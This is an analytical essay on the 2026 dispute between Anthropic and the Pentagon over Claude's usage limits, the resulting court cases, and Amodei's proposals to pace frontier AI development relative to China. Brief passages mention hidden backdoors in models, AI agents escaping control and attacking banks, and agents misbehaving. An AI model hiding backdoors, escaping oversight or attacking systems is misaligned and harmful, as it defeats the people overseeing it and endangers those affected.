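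Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyze foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of them but kept the two prohibitions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans.

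On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the department from working with it. Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was indispensable.

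Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. Amodei reportedly told employees that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater".

The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the official whose memo had justified it, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The two sides did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

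Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she set aside the designation under the older and narrower law. Michael responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the other law supported his claim, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one.

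Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The Pentagon had meanwhile found other suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of two competing models in August. As of September, the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

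### Who constrained whom?

Anthropic had very little control over how the military used Claude. Judge Lin's order describes the two restrictions as purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them, could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model after deployment. If the department had quietly used Claude to monitor Americans, Anthropic would probably not have known.

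The company's refusal still had some value, because it made the dispute public and officials who wanted Claude for these purposes would have had to break a contract. But the department could turn to other suppliers, and Hegseth told Anthropic that they had never raised such concerns. Competition among suppliers protects the government from a company that abuses its position, as Davidson and colleagues intend, but in this case it also weakened a company that was trying to restrain the government.

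The government also had a good argument, which people worried about corporate power should take seriously. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, but nobody outside Anthropic chose its executives. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. If so, the company could refuse during an operation, which would be a worrying kind of power.

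Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its restrictions on use. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but she objected to the attempt to stop other businesses from dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

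"All lawful uses" is a democratic standard only if legislators have kept the law up to date, and the bulk data purchases that Amodei wants to end are still legal. Congress could decide whether to allow them, and its decision would bind every supplier and defence secretary. Neither court case was about that question, so the dispute left voters to rely on either a company's contract or an official's restraint.

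The appeals court gave the official considerable discretion. Its majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges thought Anthropic could deny the military some of Claude's functions through the way it trains each new version, and they counted this as a security risk. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

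Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to cover deception and sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that seventeen former officials from both parties later told the court the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". If they are right, the next company may not object to the secretary's demands.

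In April the same court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That conflict was a shooting war, not the contest with China, and neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when they announced the ban. The case therefore isn't direct evidence about the rival-state argument, but it shows how an outside threat can make a court more cautious about checking the government.

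The department also turned a power meant for foreign enemies against an American company. Congress passed the older of the two laws in 2010 because it feared attacks on military systems through global supply chains. The department's 2012 instructions described the risk as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A legislature that gives the executive new powers against China should expect officials to try to use them against domestic opponents eventually.

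Michael's memo raised one concern that Davidson and colleagues share, that a developer might hide biases or backdoors in a model. But by August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, so the same concern must apply to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Independent testing of all four might reduce the risk of hidden loyalties, but replacing Claude with the others doesn't.

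AI companies could gain power relative to the government as their models improve. In April, while the ban was in force, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. The government could do without Claude because other companies sold something similar, but it might not find a substitute for a system that defended the country's networks.

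### Barak's case for distributing power

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, objects to entrusting AI to any single party, however good its intentions. His July 2026 essay *All Watched Over* takes its title from the same Richard Brautigan poem as Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barak recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who admired the poem and wanted small, cheap computers to replace the giant machines of companies such as IBM. AI is moving in the opposite direction, because developers make models more capable by using more data, electricity and chips. Barak does not want the company, the government or the AI to rule Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center".

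Barak accepts that the dangers of AI are real, but says governments have often used real dangers to justify taking away people's freedom. There were many Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was dealing with actual terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. In hindsight, he thinks the loss of liberty wasn't worth it. By the same reasoning, someone can accept Anthropic's warnings about the CCP and still worry about the powers Americans might grant in response.

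Barak also criticises the idea that the "good guys must win" and therefore must be in charge. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies first gain a commanding lead and later use it to protect freedom. Barak doubts that centralised means can produce a decentralised future, and compares the attempt to bloody revolutions that end in authoritarian rule. He wants developers to build the distribution of power into AI from the start.

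The essay is less helpful on how to do this. If the best models need enormous data centres, only a few organisations can run them, and Barak does not explain how everyone else would share control. Giving everyone the strongest hacking tools would also help criminals. Davidson and colleagues' proposal is more specific, because courts, legislatures and competing companies could have access to powerful systems without the whole world having it. Barak works at OpenAI, whose business is providing wide access, and he wrote his essay after a discussion with Sam Altman. But his principle that nobody should have "a monopoly on intelligence" would restrict OpenAI as much as Anthropic.

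### Has scrutiny of AI companies fallen?

The effect test covers both rules and attention. Trump's weakened order on AI testing is some evidence that fear of China has affected rules. Evidence that it has reduced attention to dangers at home is harder to find. Anthropic's May 2026 paper names only the authoritarian rival as a danger, but many other people were telling officials about domestic ones.

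The Pentagon dispute drew much attention to the abuse of AI by a democratic government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, retired military officers, and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities, although their employers were competing for the same military work.

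Attention to the companies also grew. The Center for AI Safety reported that public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. That month Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

Karpf argues that such evaluators would lack independence. Supervisors inside banks have authority because the government requires them to be there and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's engineers earn will eventually apply for a job there, and one who earns as much as they do will depend on the company's own funders. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Karpf's criticism is a counterexample to the displacement charge that such scrutiny has disappeared, since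 it responds to a proposal from the executive who has written most about China.

In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

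But the September surge and the lawsuit were mostly about unsafe AI, not about people using obedient AI to gain power. So scrutiny of the companies can rise while the danger of concentrated power remains neglected. The threat from China may be one reason for this neglect. Another may be that a cyberattack is easier to define in a statute than an abuse of political influence.

Companies also have a practical reason to talk about China more than about Washington, since a warning about the CCP carries no comparable risk of losing federal contracts. The government's official file on its decision to blacklist Anthropic included Amodei's January essay, which called for a hard line against AI abuses in democracies. Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished the company mainly for its criticism. The appeals court disagreed about the cause, but another chief executive who read both rulings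 would not feel sure that publishing such an essay was safe.

No survey or media study seems to have measured displacement directly. CSET's studies counted how often news articles described AI as a race, but those counts can't show whether the same readers would otherwise have learned more about the power of AI companies. Coverage of both subjects can also grow together. In an experiment, researchers could show half of a large sample of voters or legislative staff a warning about a Chinese lead and the other half a neutral text about AI, then ask both groups whether they supported audits of AI companies and limits on domestic surveillance. If support was lower among those who had read the warning, that would be much better evidence of displacement than any list of omissions.

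## Does fear of a rival limit how far developers will slow down?

Fear of China does limit how far developers will slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down, but only if the total delay was no longer than democracies' lead over China. By one estimate, the best Chinese models are only about three months behind, so this limit allows much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. A longer delay would require China to slow down as well.

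### Three steps and a limit

Employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow down before their chief executives did. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei took up the phrase about six weeks later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

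Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, and he compared studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he thought extra time would now be useful. He proposed three steps.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
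2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian states.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, and take seriously the difficulty of checking whether the other side complies.

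The first step makes the second more practical. If two companies agree to hold back, each will worry that the other is secretly training a stronger model. An evaluator inside both companies could reassure them. Nobody has comparable access to Chinese laboratories, which is one reason the third step is much harder.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but it does not think one company should pause alone. It had said that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing, according to a quotation in Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's essay. The first rival to overtake a company that paused would probably be another American company, and two of those rivals were receptive. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told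 employees OpenAI was considering slowing down.

Amodei would limit any slowdown to the lead that American companies have over China. If they slowed by more than that, he warned, projects associated with the CCP could pull ahead. Bauschard calls this "the China clause". How much delay it allows depends on which lead is used, which is estimated at three months for models in general and about twice that in cybersecurity.

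In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if legislation slowed America down. He tentatively proposed using export controls to build a lead. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months of that on safety. He now wants to start using the lead for safety while it is still much smaller than two years.

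Amodei repeated the limit in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cited AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

This is a clear case of a developer citing a rival to oppose a specific restriction on developers. But in the same essay Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block risky training, so he was using China to argue for limiting restraint rather than rejecting it.

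### How long a lead lasts

Suppose two developers advance at the same speed, and one is L months ahead. The leader then slows to a fraction s of its former speed while the follower maintains its pace. The follower gains 1 − s months of progress on the leader every month, so the lead lasts L/(1 − s) months.

| Leader's new speed | A 3-month lead lasts | A 6-month lead lasts | A 24-month lead lasts |
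|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 months | 60 months | 240 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 24 months | 96 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 0% (a pause) | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |

The leader gains the same total delay in every row, and a gentler slowdown only spreads it over a longer period. With a three-month lead and half speed, the follower catches up after six months. The leader makes three months of progress in that time, so it ends up three months behind where it would have been at full speed. At 90% speed, the follower catches up after 30 months. The leader makes 27 months of progress, which again leaves it three months behind.

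Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under his own limit on slowing down, that delay would require a lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic hopes tighter export controls could secure. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but this is true only if something slows China down too.

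If a developer can delay for only three months, the timing matters. Three months of testing the first model that can automate AI research would probably be more useful than the same time spread over several years of less dangerous models. But nobody knows in advance which model that will be, and a company that keeps putting off its delay may never take it.

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay from Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait before developers use a much stronger model in AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model, however small. In the median case, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later and be able to do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

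If these estimates are roughly right, Amodei's proposal could use up more than a three-month lead. It would fit within his limit only if the real American lead is longer than the public models suggest, or if China slows down too. Amodei also committed to voluntarily trying a 14-day waiting period. Lifland expects this to delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in force throughout. Both delays are shorter than any of the estimated leads.

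The formula assumes that both developers' speeds stay constant, but recursive self-improvement could make that assumption false. If the follower's AI began to speed up its research while the leader was slowing down, the follower might go twice as fast as before. A leader at half speed would then lose a three-month lead in two months instead of six.

### When the follower copies or steals

The formula underestimates how long the lead lasts if Chinese companies depend on distillation, because an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. If the leader slows to a fraction s of its normal speed and the follower drops to a fraction f, a lead of L months lasts L/(f − s) months, as long as f is larger than s. For example, if the follower drops to 70% and the leader to 50%, a three-month lead lasts 15 months.

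If the leader slowed to half speed, even a company that could only copy, and so always stayed three months behind, would get closer to it in ability, because the leader would make only half as much progress in those three months. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how fast they could advance without American models to learn from, so f is a guess.

If a spy steals the weights of the best American model, a three-month lead can disappear overnight, and any slowdown after that puts the American company behind. Stolen research methods could also help the follower progress faster. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could steal most of it, and says frontier laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state.

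Parrack treats this as a reason to slow down, since companies could use the time to improve their security. That is persuasive only if they do. A company that slowed its research but left its weights exposed would lose some of its lead to the slowdown and could still lose the rest if someone stole the weights.

Parrack also thinks Amodei bases his limit on the wrong advantage. By his estimate, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. As AI does more of the research, extra compute increasingly means extra researchers. Parrack estimates that, with equally capable models, the American laboratory might do research about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one. It could then run at about 53% of its full speed and still keep up with China.

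American companies probably do not have this advantage in speed yet. One year of research at that ratio would have added more than five months to their lead, but the public gap is only about three months. Perhaps copying has cancelled out the advantage, or AI does not yet do enough of the research for it to matter. Parrack's figure is better read as a forecast of how the contest will change.

He also makes an argument that does not depend on research speed. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker. A country in that position could tolerate losing its lead in models for a while, provided that export controls kept working.

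Going as fast as possible has drawbacks too. Parrack lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a steadier pace prevented some of these setbacks, developers would lose less speed than the formula implies.

### A deal first, or no slowdown at all?

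The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's limit makes his goal impossible. Amodei says the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the time would have to come from an agreement with China.

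Lifland therefore reverses Amodei's priorities. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause is meant to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and the CCP seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume work, going as slowly as they could without losing, while their government tried to slow China down.

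A pause uses up a lead faster than any other slowdown. With a three-month lead, negotiators would have about three months before China caught up, whereas the first American and Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons lasted two and a half years. Lifland's plan allows for the talks to fail, but the Chinese government might prolong them for as long as the Americans kept their pause in place. He could reply that losing a few months matters less than building AI that nobody can control.

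A lead would also make an agreement safer to try. Suppose both countries promise to develop AI at half speed and China secretly continues at full speed. If American inspectors discover this after two months, the United States has lost one month of its lead and can speed up again. A country with no lead would already be behind when it found out.

But an agreement to slow down equally would also preserve the American lead, and Chinese leaders would surely notice this. They would probably want something in return, and the obvious offer is access to advanced chips. Amodei rules that out, because he wants the United States to seek agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills on chips and argues that America can restrain China by means other than speed. Such measures could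 lengthen the lead and allow more delay at home, but they would also make China less willing to enter any agreement.

Early Chinese reactions were hostile. The Russian state outlet Sputnik International, describing an article in China's *Global Times*, said Amodei had called for measures to restrict Chinese development (*Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’*, 2026). Some American critics had the same complaint. Shultz accused him of promoting an AI Cold War while denying it, and noted that he had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China" (*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, 2026).

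Other critics thought he was being too soft. Leavy called the plan a gift to China and praised Trump's instincts about the contest. Leavy is partly right, because any slowdown that China does not match will shorten the American lead. But a three-month delay would still be worthwhile if testing in that time stopped an American system from escaping control, though not if companies spent it on paperwork.

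Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is not in a country's own interest. They thought racing would greatly increase the danger of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to work. They also doubted that the winner could completely dominate the losers. In their view, international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the hoped-for benefits of racing with much less risk.

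Governments might deter each other from breaking an agreement by threatening to sabotage any project that broke it, so that neither side gained by cheating. Each government would need to detect the other's projects reliably, and a badly designed threat could start the war it was meant to prevent. But if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a lead doesn't bring domination, falling a few months behind would be a setback rather than a disaster, and Amodei's limit on slowing down would be much too strict.

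### Speed, restraint and cooperation

In autumn 2026, American officials and executives used the threat from China to support all three. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reported that on 8 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled away in AI "then nothing else would matter". The article added that Trump had issued similar warnings, largely aimed at people who wanted to restrict data centres or slow AI development. At the time, state legislators were proposing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, mostly over electricity bills, water and noise.

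Four days later, Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and used this to explain how far developers could safely slow down. But the two men drew nearly opposite conclusions. Bessent was thinking about what America would lose by falling behind, while Amodei also had to consider what might happen if America built AI too quickly.

The US and Chinese governments took a small step towards cooperation when Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)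 reports that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Amodei later praised the channel as an "incident reporting hotline".

A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If Chinese AI agents escaped and began attacking American banks, Beijing could call to say it had not ordered the attack and explain how to stop it. But a hotline does not require either country to slow down, and a government that feared embarrassment might not call. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Beijing did not immediately comment on the announcement, although Xi had said AI must develop under human control. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

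On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can let auditors in without slowing down. The Accord also leaves enforcement largely to the industry, which Karpf had objected to in Amodei's own plan.

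By the end of September, the US government had endorsed a voluntary version of something like Amodei's first step and made a modest start on his third. It had not accepted the second, which would have limited the pace of progress, and Trump had rejected a coordinated slowdown partly because of China. So far, Washington has treated China mainly as a reason to move fast and has limited cooperation to measures that do not slow American companies down.

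This could still change, because fear of what Chinese AI might do is also a reason to talk to the people building it. Bessent had said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. Less than a month later, in early October, he told Axios that AI laboratories must take responsibility for their risks and that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China, according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*.
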